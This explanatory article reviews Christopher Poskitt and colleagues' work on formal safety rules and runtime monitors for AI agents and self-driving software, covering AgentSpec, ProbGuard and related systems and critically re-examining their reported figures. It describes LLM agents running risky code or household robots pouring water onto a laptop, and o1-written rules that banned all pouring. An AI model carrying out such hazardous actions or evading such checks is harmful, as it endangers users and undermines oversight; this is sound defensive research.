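# Christopher M. Poskitt's case for formal specification and rule enforcement in AI agent safety

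## What does Poskitt argue, and where does the view come from?

Christopher M. Poskitt is a software engineering researcher at Singapore Management University. With Haoyu Wang, Jun Sun and others, he argues that people who build or deploy AI agents should write the agents' safety limits as constraints precise enough for a program to check, and enforce them while the agents run. The view comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical logic to state what software must do and to check whether it does. It builds most directly on a series of papers about self-driving cars and traffic law.

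Poskitt completed a doctorate at the University of York in 2014 on methods for proving the correctness of graph programs, which rewrite networks of nodes and links. From 2013 to 2016 he worked at ETH Zurich with the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer. He then studied how to test and defend industrial control systems, and after that began the work on cars.

### The terms

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as running code or calling tools, and reacts to the results. A specification is a precise statement, in a form that a program can check, of what the agent must or must not do. For example, a specification for an agent that pays household bills might forbid any payment above $200 without the owner's approval. A trace is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run, such as opening the inbox, reading the electricity bill and paying $90.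 A predicate is a true-or-false test on the agent's state or planned action, such as "the recipient is a family member".

Runtime monitoring means checking the agent against the specification while it runs, for example by texting the owner when the agent makes a $500 payment. Runtime enforcement also intervenes, in this case by holding the payment back.

Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements about order and time, like "never pay the same bill twice" or "send a receipt within ten seconds". Model checking computes whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a specification, or with what probability. For example, it can use the layout of a board game and the odds of the dice to compute the chance that a player finishes without landing on the penalty square.

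Two other methods can restrain the bill-paying agent. A model-based guardrail uses a language model or classifier to make the judgement, for example by checking whether each payment request looks like a scam. Alignment training changes the agent's own model, for example by rewarding it for asking before it spends. A guarantee is a claim that holds whenever its stated assumptions hold, such as "The lift will not move with its doors open, provided the door sensor works." It differs from a success rate, such as "The lift behaved in 98 of 100 trials."

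### The argument

Poskitt's argument starts from how agents choose what to do. In conventional software, a programmer fixes the paths the code can take. In *ProbGuard* (2026), Wang, Wei, Poskitt and Jun Sun note that an agent's behaviour instead emerges from the model's stochastic (partly random) reasoning and feedback from the agent's surroundings. A small change of context can change the behaviour, so reading an agent's code or watching one good run can't establish what it will do on the next run.

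Wang and Wei argue that agents misread ambiguous instructions, take harmful actions and behave inconsistently, and that these problems resemble bugs, specification gaps and nondeterminism, which software engineers have dealt with for decades. The opacity and adaptivity of the underlying models, they add, make the problems worse. They give mundane examples, in which an agent skips a confirmation step, misclassifies an object before handling it, or grants someone elevated privileges because an instruction was unclear. The comparison matters because software engineering remedies are only worth trying if agent failures are similar in kind to the ones engineers already know. Yet Wang and Wei assert the resemblance in a sentence, without sorting a collection of real agent failures to see how many fit.

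Poskitt also argues that each organisation needs a way to write its own limits for an agent. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of an agent that adjusts medication doses automatically. A hospital with strict human oversight may regard this as unsafe, while a research laboratory may allow it in order to speed up experimental trials, so no limit fixed once by the agent's developer will suit both. Wang and colleagues add that most existing safeguards assess risk before execution, so nothing stops the agent if it then departs from the expected course.

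Wang and Wei therefore conclude that "formally grounded safety constraints should become first-class elements of agent software design", on a par with type systems, contracts and runtime monitors in ordinary software. A type system rejects a program that tries to add a number to a name. A contract specifies what must be true before a piece of code runs and what must be true when it finishes (several of Poskitt's papers from the Zurich years are about contracts). Both state requirements separately, in a form that people can read and a machine can check. Doing the same for agents means writing the safety limit as a separate object instead of leaving it in the prompt or the developer's head.

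The argument also requires that someone can write the limit down. Wang and Wei assume that domain experts will define what counts as unsafe. How reasonable that assumption is depends on the domain, and the driving research offers the most experience with it.

### Three systems for driving

In *Research Statement*, Poskitt (2025) presents the driving papers as one sequence, from specification and testing through enforcement to repair. All three systems work on Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, and were tested only in simulators.

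In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) objected to the usual criterion for passing a simulated test drive, which is that the car arrives without a collision. A car that jumps every red light could meet it. They replaced that criterion with China's traffic regulations, written in signal temporal logic, a logic for quantities that vary over time, such as speed.

Take the yellow-light clause of Article 38. In English translation, it allows vehicles that have already crossed the stop line to continue. LawBreaker's version has two halves. One covers the car that has not yet reached the line: whenever the light is yellow and the stop line is close ahead, the car must come to a halt within three time steps. Leaving out a condition about the lane, the formula is:

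G ( (light = yellow ∧ stoplineAhead(3.5) ∧ ¬stoplineAhead(0)) → F[0,3] (speed < 0.5) )

G means "always" and F[0,3] means "at some point in the next three time steps". The symbols ∧, ¬ and → stand for "and", "not" and "if … then". The predicate stoplineAhead(n) is true when a stop line lies within distance n.

The other half obliges a car that is already on the line to be moving within two time steps. The regulation only permits such a car to go on, so requiring it to move was a decision that went beyond the text. Sun and colleagues explain that traffic laws leave a good deal to common sense, that a test needs a more precise requirement, and that users can change the number of steps. They could describe 57 of the 60 relevant rules and test 24. Most of the shortfall came from limits of the simulator, such as its lack of railway tracks. Article 65, which requires drivers to obey the instructions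 of ferry staff, was too vague to formalise.

To find violations, LawBreaker then works out the distinct ways of breaking a formula. For example, a rule of the form "always, if a or b, then c" fails if a occurs without c, or if b does. LawBreaker scores each simulated run by how close it came to a violation and generates new traffic scenarios from the runs that came closest. Apollo broke 14 of the 24 laws, and 173 of the generated test cases caused accidents. In six comparisons, this guided search covered on average only 0.75 to 4.75 more of 82 possible violations than randomly generated scenarios did, which suggests that much of the value came from having the laws written down to test against.

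In *REDriver*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) moved from finding violations to preventing them through runtime enforcement, which they define as observing a running system and modifying it minimally so that certain properties hold. REDriver sits between the part of Apollo that plans a path and the part that steers. It checks the planned path against the formalised laws and computes a robustness value, which measures how far the path is from a violation. If the value falls below a threshold, REDriver calculates which variable would raise it most and changes that one. In their worked example, the planned path brings the car within 8.15 metres of the stop line at a light that will turn red. The robustness at that point is 6.15 and the threshold is 10, so REDriver moves the point back by 7.7 metres and leaves the rest of the path unchanged.

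At a double-lined junction, Apollo alone obeyed the traffic-light law in 40 of 100 runs, while Apollo with REDriver at its best setting obeyed it in 99. At a single-direction junction, the figure rose from 18 to 96. At a busy T-junction, it rose only from 45 to 55 because Apollo's emergency stop command overrides the repaired path. Raising REDriver's threshold setting from 0.9 to 1.0 cut the single-direction result from 96 to 35, since the system began correcting paths that needed no correction. Sun and colleagues counted a law as successfully enforced if the average pass rate exceeded 50%, so successful enforcement does not mean guaranteed compliance.

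In *FixDrive*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) criticise their own earlier method, REDriver. They argue that its corrections should be a last resort because they are low-level numerical adjustments that users struggle to interpret. The corrections also come too late for some mistakes. For example, if Apollo has wrongly predicted that an oncoming car will not be in its way, REDriver cannot reverse the decision not to yield. FixDrive instead works offline, using the record of a drive that included a violation. It picks out the moment of the violation and the near miss just before it, and sends pictures of both, with a text description, to a version of GPT-4. The model replies with a short rule in a fixed format, consisting of a triggering event, conditions and changes to the driving settings. One such rule tells Apollo to keep larger following and yielding distances whenever a vehicle is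 less than 10 metres ahead.

In eight scenarios, Apollo alone passed between 0% and 20% of runs, REDriver scored 0% in four of them, and the successful FixDrive repairs passed 100% in all eight. The 100% results from how Sun and colleagues selected repairs, since they counted one as successful only if it removed the violation. Across the scenarios, between 15% and 100% of generated repairs worked, and in four scenarios fewer than half did. But FixDrive costs $0.08 and takes under 15 minutes per violation, so it is sensible to generate several repairs and keep one that works in simulation.

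The agent papers reuse much of this. AgentSpec's rules, like FixDrive's, pair a triggering event with conditions and a response, and ProbGuard uses LawBreaker's formalised laws in its driving experiments. But traffic law existed before anyone formalised it, and its terms mostly refer to things a car can measure. An organisation that deploys an agent to handle email or money usually has no such code to translate, so it has to decide on its own rules before it can formalise them.

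### What Poskitt has said, and about what

Poskitt shares this position with a group of co-authors. Yang Sun is first author of the three driving papers and Haoyu Wang of the two agent papers; Poskitt and Jun Sun are co-authors of all five. In his own research statement, dated 16 December 2025, Poskitt describes an interest in adapting "traditional software quality techniques" to complex systems such as autonomous vehicles, critical infrastructure "and (more recently) AI agents". He does not mention agents elsewhere in the statement or argue the case at length, and none of the 14 works he highlights is an agent paper.

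Poskitt's curriculum vitae lists AgentSpec as a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering, but the most recent invited talk it lists, given at the National University of Singapore on 13 June 2025, was about making autonomous vehicles comply with traffic laws. The research summary on Poskitt's home page covers control systems, concurrency and graph programs, but not agents. Readers therefore have to take Poskitt's argument about agents from the joint papers.

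Wang and colleagues write that model-based safeguards fall short in robustness, interpretability and adaptability. Their example is ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate the possible results of an agent's actions. They grant that it identifies risks, but object that its judgements are hard to interpret, that it cannot stop an action, and that an adversary could manipulate it. These papers still give language models a role. FixDrive uses one to write the repair rules, and an AgentSpec rule can call one to re-examine a planned action. Sun and colleagues object to relying on a multimodal model alone for live driving decisions, because its answers are slow and uncertain.

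The contrast with alignment training is largely implied. The closest explicit statement is about cars. Sun and colleagues argue in the FixDrive paper that methods that train driving software to imitate people often generalise poorly or overfit, because limited data do not capture how human drivers decide. It would be unfair to extend that criticism to the training of language models. The medication example is more relevant. If a hospital and a laboratory use the same model and need opposite behaviour from it, training one fixed limit into the model cannot satisfy both, although a model trained to follow each operator's instructions might. Wang and Wei design their monitor to make no assumption about how the agent selects its actions, so an operator could use it with either a well-trained or a badly trained model.

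## How does an AgentSpec rule stop an unsafe action, and how well did it work?

AgentSpec is a small language for writing safety limits, with software that applies them while an agent runs. Wang and colleagues built it on LangChain, a widely used framework for LLM agents. They tried it on an agent that writes and runs code, a simulated household robot and the Apollo driving software.

### A transfer to Bob

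In their introductory example, a user asks an agent with access to a bank account to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son and receives money regularly, so the payment should go through without fuss. But the user may also know a new employee called Bob, and the agent might pick the wrong one. This rule guards against that:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check
    !is_to_family_member
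enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule. The check is a list of predicates, where "!" means "not". The enforcement is what AgentSpec does if they are all true, so the check describes the dangerous case rather than the permitted one.

Suppose the agent decides to transfer the money to the employee. The planned transfer triggers the rule before any money moves. AgentSpec evaluates the predicate, finds that the recipient is not a family member, pauses the agent and asks the user whether to go ahead. If the user agrees, the agent makes the transfer; otherwise, AgentSpec ends the task. If the agent had chosen the son, the predicate would have been false and the payment would have gone through without AgentSpec asking the user.

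The Python function is_to_family_member checks whether Bob is family, and someone has to write that function. It will distinguish the two Bobs if it looks up the account number in a list of relatives, but if it compares only first names, it will treat the employee as family and the rule won't fire when it should. Someone who reads only the rule can't tell which check the function uses.

### What happens when a rule fires

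A rule is a triple r = (η, P, E), where η is the triggering event, P is a set of predicates, and E is a sequence of enforcement functions. When η occurs, AgentSpec evaluates the predicates on the user's instruction and the trace so far. If all of them are true, the agent has violated the rule, and AgentSpec applies the enforcement functions, each of which alters the trace.

A LangChain agent works in a loop of planning an action, carrying it out and reading the result. AgentSpec intercepts this loop just before an action runs, just after an action returns a result, and when the agent declares the task finished. Developers can also add events for their own domain, such as a robot starting to pour or a car detecting rain.

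There are four kinds of enforcement:

- stop replaces the planned action with one that ends the task.
- user_inspection lets a person decide whether the action goes ahead.
- invoke_action carries out an action that the rule's author chose in advance, such as slowing a car down.
- llm_self_examine tells the model that its plan broke the rule and has it plan again.

In self-examination, the model reads a warning and then chooses again. Wang and colleagues write the agent's original action as Δ(u, s), where u is the user's instruction, s is the current state and Δ is the agent's way of choosing. They write the corrective action as Δ(u, s′), where s′ is the state after the model has read the warning. The agent uses the same Δ for both choices, and the formal definition doesn't require AgentSpec to check the second action before the agent carries it out, so the rule lets the model reconsider without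 limiting what it can choose. None of the four rules printed in the paper uses self-examination, and the experiments don't test it separately.

A rule that ends in `stop` can guarantee that the forbidden action will not run, provided that the predicates return the right answer and the agent can act only through the loop. For a code agent, however, AgentSpec treats a whole Python program as one action, so the predicates check the program's text before it starts but do not monitor what it does afterwards.

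A check in an AgentSpec rule can negate a predicate or require several at once, but it has no "or" and none of the temporal operators that LawBreaker used for traffic law. A limit such as "send a receipt within ten seconds" needs a Python predicate that works out the timing from the trace. Leaving these operators out keeps the rules short enough for a non-specialist to read, but moves the harder parts of a specification into ordinary code. The definitions also don't specify which rule takes priority when two fire together and require different actions.

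### The code experiment

The test cases for the code agent came from *RedCode*, by Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024). Their RedCode-Exec collection covers 25 kinds of risk, including deleting sensitive files, opening a connection that gives an outsider control of the machine, and generating predictable random numbers. They took 12 from earlier benchmarks and derived the other 13 from a public catalogue of software weaknesses. For each risk, they wrote one program by hand, had language models produce variants, for example by renaming variables or switching libraries, and kept 30. They also translated the programs into plain English requests.

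Wang and colleagues gave the agent risky requests of all 25 kinds and wrote one rule for each kind. For instance, the rule for catching visits to risky websites fires when the agent is about to run a Python program. It checks whether the program fetches a page from outside an approved list and then outputs the content. If so, a person inspects the program. The researchers did these inspections themselves and allowed a program if they judged it harmless.

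Their abstract reports that AgentSpec prevents unsafe executions in over 90% of cases, but they do not show how they reached the figure. Adding up their results for the 25 categories gives these totals:

| Outcome (totals calculated from the per-category results) | Cases |
|---|---|
| Risky requests | 750 |
| Agent tried to run a program | 422 |
| A rule fired | 333 |
| Reviewers then allowed the program | 58 |
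| Reviewers stopped the program | 275 |

Rules fired on 333 of 422 attempts, or 79%. In two categories, the requests called for a program with a missing default case or a duplicate key, but the agent wrote programs without those flaws, so the rules had nothing to catch. It's reasonable to leave out these two categories, and doing so gives 333 of 364, or 91%, which is presumably the source of the claim.

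However, the rules did not prevent harm every time they fired, because the reviewers let 58 of the 333 flagged programs through as harmless. These included all 24 in the category "unsafe deserialization", which means turning stored data back into live program objects without checking it first. The technique can let an attacker run code, but the data in these programs was benign. The reviewers also allowed every flagged program that listed sensitive files, wrote risky content into files or monitored the system. Without the 58, the rules caught 275 of 306 programs, or just under 90%, if every program they missed was harmful. The headline figure is therefore roughly right for risks that the rule writers knew of in advance.

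Of the 31 programs that the rules missed (again leaving out the two empty categories), 22 had a side-channel vulnerability, which leaks a secret through something incidental, such as how long a calculation takes. The rule for that category fired on only 3 of 25 programs. Wang and colleagues don't explain why, but a plausible reason is that these programs contain no telltale command or file name for a predicate to find. In 16 other categories, a rule fired every time the agent tried to run something.

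Some of the protection came from the model itself. The agent ran no program in 328 of the 750 cases, which the researchers attributed to refusal, and it never tried to carry out a request to delete sensitive files.

The experiment used only requests designed to be risky, not ordinary programming work, so the results don't show how often a developer who uses the agent all day would see false alarms. This matters because each alarm interrupts someone, and people who see many pointless warnings may start approving them without reading them.

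### Risks that nobody listed

Wang and colleagues developed the hand-written rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of each risk. Guo and colleagues had used such descriptions, together with the hand-written programs, to generate RedCode's test cases, so the rules and the tests share an origin. The experiment shows that someone who knows about a risk can write a rule that catches many variants of it, which saves writing a separate rule for every file or website. On average, each code rule covered 30 cases.

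The evaluation can't show how a set of rules would handle a kind of risk missing from the list. No trigger and check would describe the action, so the agent would carry on. The researchers accept that new risks will need more rules.

### Robots and cars

The robot tasks came from *SafeAgentBench* (2024), a benchmark of 750 household tasks, 450 of them hazardous. Agents perform the tasks in a simulator using 17 high-level actions. Wang and colleagues used 12 rules to cover 250 risky cases. In one, the robot is told to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop, and it plans the steps to do so. A rule triggered by pouring checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. The laptop isn't, so AgentSpec stops the robot before it pours. This rule alone prevented 96 of the risky cases.

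Without AgentSpec, the share of hazardous instructions that the robot carried out ranged from 0% for damage from spilled liquids to 78.57% for breaking and dropping things. With AgentSpec, it carried out none in any of the ten categories. Its completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, so the rules prevented about one in thirteen of the safe tasks it would otherwise have finished.

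That is a good trade-off, especially since the models behind such robots provide little protection themselves. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), agents tested on SafeAgentBench rejected at most 10% of hazardous instructions. But the simulator suits written rules unusually well, because it has so few actions that a rule's author can consider each one, and a short list of wettable objects covers many cases. According to the same review, safety tests for robots remain concentrated in household simulators and provide less evidence about realistic deployment.

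In driving, AgentSpec achieved 100% compliance in all eight scenarios, which included running a red light, speeding in fog and failing to yield on a left turn. The rules were FixDrive repairs that had already worked in simulation, so the test mainly shows that AgentSpec can express them and apply them correctly. The test provides no evidence about how well rules restrain a language model, because Apollo, the driving system, is not an LLM agent.

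AgentSpec's checks add little to an agent's running time. Reading in a rule took an average of 1.42 milliseconds, and evaluating the predicates took 2.83 milliseconds for the code agent and 1.11 for the robot. The agents' own runs averaged 25.4 and 9.82 seconds. These figures exclude the time enforcement takes. Stopping an action is almost instant, but self-examination requires another model call, and user inspection takes as long as the user needs to respond.

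### Rules written by a language model

Writing rules by hand takes time, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, which they considered the best model available, write them. They gave it a description of each agent and its tools, and three sample rules with their predicates. For the code agent and the robot, they added a tenth of the risky cases as examples and tested the rules on the rest. People still decided what counted as unsafe. The researchers supplied RedCode's risk descriptions, ten household safety guidelines they had summarised by hand from the robot dataset, and the traffic laws, and o1 turned these requirements into rules and code.

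| Agent | Rules by o1 | Risky cases tested | Caught or prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 25 | 675 | 87.26% |
| Robot | 10 | 225 | 95.56% |
| Driving | 6 | 8 | 62.50% (5 of 8) |

The 87.26% for o1's rules and the 91% for hand-written rules are not directly comparable, so they don't show that o1 did almost as well. The researchers must have counted differently, because 87.26% of 675 cases is 589, and the agent tried to run anything in only 422 cases in the first experiment. The unseen code cases were also not very new, since RedCode's 30 cases per risk are variants of a single program and o1 had seen about three of each.

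Wang and colleagues label their robot results inconsistently. They report 95.56% "precision" and 70.96% "recall" for o1's rules. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are risky, and recall is the share of risky cases that the rules flag. But their text describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases caught, which is recall, so they may have swapped the two labels. If the rules caught 215 of the 225 risky cases (95.56%) and also flagged 88 safe ones, then 215 of 303 alarms (70.96%) were correct. The paper doesn't give these counts, so this is only a reconstruction, but it would mean that nearly three in ten alarms were false. The abstract of the version they published in April 2026 keeps the original labels.

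Some of o1's rules were too narrow. When asked for a rule to protect critical configuration files, o1 sometimes treated only the files named in its examples as sensitive, so the rule missed others in the same folder. A rule about misplacing lit candles did not check whether the robot was holding one. Another did not prohibit putting a kettle full of wine on the stove. o1's driving rule for fog or rain applied the 30 km/h speed limit only in the fast lane, and its rules for two traffic-light scenarios didn't specify the right behaviour.

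Other rules were too broad. Given the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", o1 banned all pouring, even watering houseplants. Wang and colleagues recommend stating requirements more precisely. Newer models may well avoid the speed limit mistake, but the pouring guideline doesn't specify which results are unsafe, so any model would have to guess.

A rule could pass the test and still be a poor one. FixDrive's collision rule makes the car keep its distance from a vehicle ahead, while o1's rule stops it suddenly whenever it detects an obstacle within five metres. Both counted as successes because the test measured only whether the car had broken the law.

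## Can a monitor step in before a rule is broken?

AgentSpec checks an agent's actions one at a time. Wang, Wei, Poskitt and Jun Sun object that some dangers build up over several harmless-looking actions, so a rule that triggers at the moment of danger may trigger too late. Their example is a household agent that must never leave the kitchen for longer than a set time while the stove is on. Turning on the stove and walking into the next room are each safe, but when the time runs out, the agent is out of the kitchen and the pan may already be burning.

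Someone could write an AgentSpec rule that forbids the agent to leave while the stove is on, but that rule would also stop it from fetching salt from the pantry. Whether leaving is safe depends on how likely the agent is to come back in time, given where it is now and how it usually behaves. Wang and Wei's system, ProbGuard, estimates this likelihood from records of earlier runs. They called a 2025 version Pro2Guard and presented it as runtime enforcement. The 2026 title uses "monitoring" instead, which fits better because the system in its standard form only advises the agent. Predictive monitors are an established topic in runtime verification, and *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) cites Pro2Guard as a case where the monitored system is itself an LLM agent.

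### From recorded runs to a probability

A domain expert begins by defining what counts as unsafe. In the stove example, a state is unsafe when the stove is on, the agent is outside the kitchen and the time limit has passed. ProbGuard turns these three conditions into predicates and represents every state of the house as a vector of their truth values, a technique called predicate abstraction. The vector (1, 0, 0) means that the stove is on, the agent is not in the kitchen and the limit has not passed. The vector leaves out everything else, such as what is in the pan. Three predicates allow at most eight vectors, and the developer removes any that make no sense.

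ProbGuard then counts how often one vector follows another in the recorded traces. In an example about forks and microwaves, the chance of moving from "fork outside, microwave off" to "microwave on", estimated from the agent's records, is 31 in 184.

Plain frequencies have a weakness. If a transition never occurred in the records, its estimated probability is zero, and the monitor treats a rare accident as an impossible one. ProbGuard therefore smooths the counts:

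P(sⱼ | sᵢ) = (nᵢⱼ + α) / (nᵢ + kᵢα)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from state sᵢ to state sⱼ, nᵢ is the total number of recorded moves out of sᵢ, and kᵢ is the number of states that can follow sᵢ. Wang and Wei set α to 1, which adds one to the count of each possible move. Moves that the developer has ruled out keep a probability of zero.

The result is a discrete-time Markov chain, which is a finite set of states with a fixed probability for each transition between them. The safety requirement is the temporal logic formula AG ¬unsafe, which means that the agent never enters an unsafe state on any possible path. Few agents would satisfy this outright, because a single unsafe path violates it, however improbable that path is. So ProbGuard uses PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, to compute the probability that a run from the current state never becomes unsafe. ProbGuard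 intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold θ, so a higher θ makes the monitor stricter.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the records contain 27 moves out of the state "stove on, agent outside". In 23 of them the agent went on to a safe finish, in two it stayed where it was, and in two the limit ran out. Smoothing gives probabilities of 24/30, 3/30 and 3/30, or 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Let x be the probability of staying safe from this state. A safe finish contributes 0.8, an unsafe one contributes nothing, and if the agent stays put it faces the same odds again:

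x = 0.8 + 0.1x, so x = 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.889

With a threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard raises an alert. The raw counts would have given 23/25, or 0.92, and no alert, so smoothing alone causes this one. Ten times as many records in the same proportions would give about 0.917 after smoothing, and no alert. When records are sparse, the counts added by smoothing can affect the result as much as the agent's behavior does.

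The calculation also depends on the task having a safe end. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built a separate Markov-chain monitor for agents that might leak data. In their chain, the probability of an eventual violation was 1 from every state, because an agent can't undo having read a password and so risk accumulates. They therefore computed the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps, and ProbGuard can set the same kind of limit.

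ProbGuard took an average of 430 milliseconds per decision to compute the probability. Since the chain does not change during a run, ProbGuard can compute the answer for every state in advance and look it up, which takes 5 to 8 milliseconds for the smallest chains and 28 milliseconds for those with 16 states. Each added predicate can double the number of states, so a detailed description of the agent's surroundings soon requires a lot of computation.

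### Warnings on the road

Wang and Wei first tested the predictions on Apollo, which is driving software, not an LLM agent. They recorded 30 runs of each of seven scenarios that lead to violations, and used those runs to learn the chains.

Traffic laws often contain deadlines, which a Markov chain can't track by itself because it has no memory of when something began. ProbGuard therefore adds a countdown to the state. For example, a car must start moving within ten seconds of a green light if the way is clear. When the light turns green, the countdown starts at 100 control cycles of a tenth of a second each. It returns to idle if the car moves, and leads to a violation state if it runs out. Missing the deadline then means reaching a bad state, which the rest of the method can already handle.

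The table shows how many seconds, on average, each warning came before the violation. REDriver, the comparison system, measures how far a planned path is from breaking a law. Its results are from the strictest of the three settings tested.

| Scenario | ProbGuard, θ = 0.3 | ProbGuard, θ = 0.5 | ProbGuard, θ = 0.7 | REDriver, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
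| 2. Stopping at red | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
| 3. Collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| 4. Stopping at red | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| 5. Stopping at red | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| 6. Collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
| 7. Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms on safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% | not reported |

The abstract reports warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead. That figure requires a threshold of 0.7, at which every safe run also set off an alarm, making the alarm useless. At 0.3 there were no false alarms, and the longest warning was 15.84 seconds. But at that threshold ProbGuard warns only when it estimates the chance of a violation to be above 70%, and in three scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead. Wang and Wei count all seven violations as predicted, although the average lead in scenario 4 was 0.01 seconds, which is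 shorter than one control cycle.

They attribute the false alarms to the strict threshold and to errors in the learned chain. The training data may also have contributed, since a chain learned from scenarios picked for their violations could overstate the danger of an ordinary drive.

The comparison with REDriver is closer than Wang and Wei suggest. At the threshold that produced no false alarms, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver's strictest setting in two scenarios, at the same time in two and later in three. Without a false-alarm rate for REDriver, it's hard to know which settings to compare.

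Wang and Wei's better argument is that a probability threshold means the same thing for every law. REDriver's threshold doesn't, because Sun and colleagues calculate the margin for "A and B" as the smaller of the margins for A and B, even if one is a speed and the other a distance. With the threshold set at 0.4, REDriver gave no advance warning in three of the seven scenarios. ProbGuard estimates probabilities instead. In scenario 3, for instance, it put the collision risk for a slow-moving car at 47.15% with no priority traffic ahead and 56.78% with a priority vehicle there. Wang and Wei call such estimates well calibrated, but they don't report whether about 47 in 100 cars in the first situation went on to crash. Nor did they measure whether Apollo could use the warnings to avoid the violations.

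### What happens when an LLM agent gets the warning

The household experiment did include interventions. Wang and Wei tested an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on tasks from SafeAgentBench. They again learned each chain from 30 traces. When ProbGuard predicted a risk, it either halted the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

The warning gives the safety rule that might be broken, the current state, and the transition that makes a violation likely, with its probability. Suppose the agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on, and ProbGuard estimates the probability of staying safe at 0.86, below the threshold of 0.9. The agent reads the warning and ideally turns off the stove before leaving. But the warning is only text, so the agent can still leave with the stove on.

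| Response | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed | Completions lost per unsafe outcome avoided (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | – |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 0.91 |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 0.95 |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 1.10 |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 1.29 |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 0.44 |

Halting at the strictest threshold nearly eliminated unsafe outcomes, but the agent then finished only about one task in ten. The last column shows how many completions were lost for each unsafe outcome avoided. The figure at this threshold was 1.29, and cancelling tasks at random would give 1.46, so the monitor was only modestly better than chance at picking which runs to stop. Looser thresholds made this choice better but left far more unsafe outcomes.

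The warning gave a much better trade-off between safety and task completion. It cut unsafe outcomes by about two thirds, and the agent completed 80.4% as many tasks as it did without a monitor. The abstract's "80.4% task completion" refers to this ratio, not the share of tasks completed, which was 47.74%. About one run in seven still ended unsafely, which is a high rate for accidents as serious as a kitchen fire.

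It isn't clear that the agent improved because of what the warning said. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four newer models predictions written by language models rather than computed from Markov chains. In office-style digital tasks, optional predictions lowered the safety scores of Qwen3.5-27B by 3.41 points and GLM-5.3-Flash by 1.87, but raised those of Gemini-3.7-Flash by 0.61 and GPT-5.6-Terra by 2.61. When a predicted violation blocked the action until the agent revised it, all four scores rose, by 2.69 to 10.09 points, but task completion fell for three models. In household tasks, the results were mixed even with blocking.

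Zhao and colleagues then replaced the content of the blocking system's predictions with irrelevant text. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose by another 3.46 points, while its completion score fell by 10.49 points. Some of the benefit of a warning may therefore come from the interruption, regardless of its content. Agents had to request Zhao and colleagues' optional predictions and often didn't, whereas ProbGuard sends its alerts automatically. But the 14.07% figure may also partly reflect the effect of interruption. Sending the household agent equally frequent alerts at random moments would settle this, but Wang and Wei report no such experiment.

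They also compare ProbGuard with AgentSpec, though more on token use and convenience than on safety. ProbGuard used 12.05% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) because it stopped risky runs early. They add that it removes the need for hand-written rules, which is only partly true, because someone still has to define the unsafe states, choose the predicates and list the possible transitions. This took about 200 lines of Python for the household agent. Where an expert can name the dangerous action in advance, a plain rule seems simpler. On tasks from the same benchmark, AgentSpec's rules stopped every hazardous instruction and interfered little with the safe tasks. The two experiments used different task selections and measures, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest reserving ProbGuard for dangers like the stove, where no single action causes the harm.

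### The statistical guarantee

Wang and Wei also prove a theorem about how far ProbGuard's probabilities can be from the truth. It belongs to a framework called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. If the method has collected enough traces, then

Pr( |estimated probability − true probability| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

"Approximately" refers to the permitted error ε and "probably" to the confidence 1 − δ. They choose ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so the learned chain's estimate would be within ten percentage points of the true value at least 95 times in 100. That is a wide margin for a strict monitor. In the example of the agent leaving the kitchen, an estimate of 0.86 would be compatible with a true value of 0.96, which is above the threshold of 0.9.

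The experiments do not meet even this standard. The theory requires between 185 and 1,016 traces for driving and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household agent, but Wang and Wei used 30 per scenario or task. They say they wanted to test whether the monitor was useful with a realistic number of traces, rather than to certify it. Their results are therefore success rates without a guarantee.

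The requirements are so large because small errors in each step can add up to a large error over a whole run. Suppose a car stays in its current state with probability 0.99998 per cycle and moves to a safe or an unsafe state with probability 0.00001 each. Its chance of ending up safe is one half. If the learned chain puts the probability of the unsafe move at 0.00003 instead, an error of only 0.00002, the estimate drops to one quarter. Apollo's chains are much like this, since the car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time. For these chains, Wang and Wei drop smoothing and return to plain frequencies, which reduces the requirement to the figures above. However, the resulting guarantee is weaker because it covers only the one property that the monitor checks. Moves missing from the records are also given zero probability again.

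Dhodapkar and Pishori suggest that about 200 traces are enough training data. Their chain has just five states, from "safe" to "violated". It predicted the next state correctly 65.6% of the time after training on 35 traces and 72.3% after 178, with little improvement beyond that. Their traces covered 40 different tasks, so a chain for a single task may need fewer.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) recommends probabilistic monitoring where violations are severe and irreversible, on the grounds that it offers early warnings "with PAC-style accuracy bounds". An operator who follows that advice would first have to collect the traces, which for a household agent could take anywhere from a few hundred runs to an impractical number.

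### What the predicates leave out

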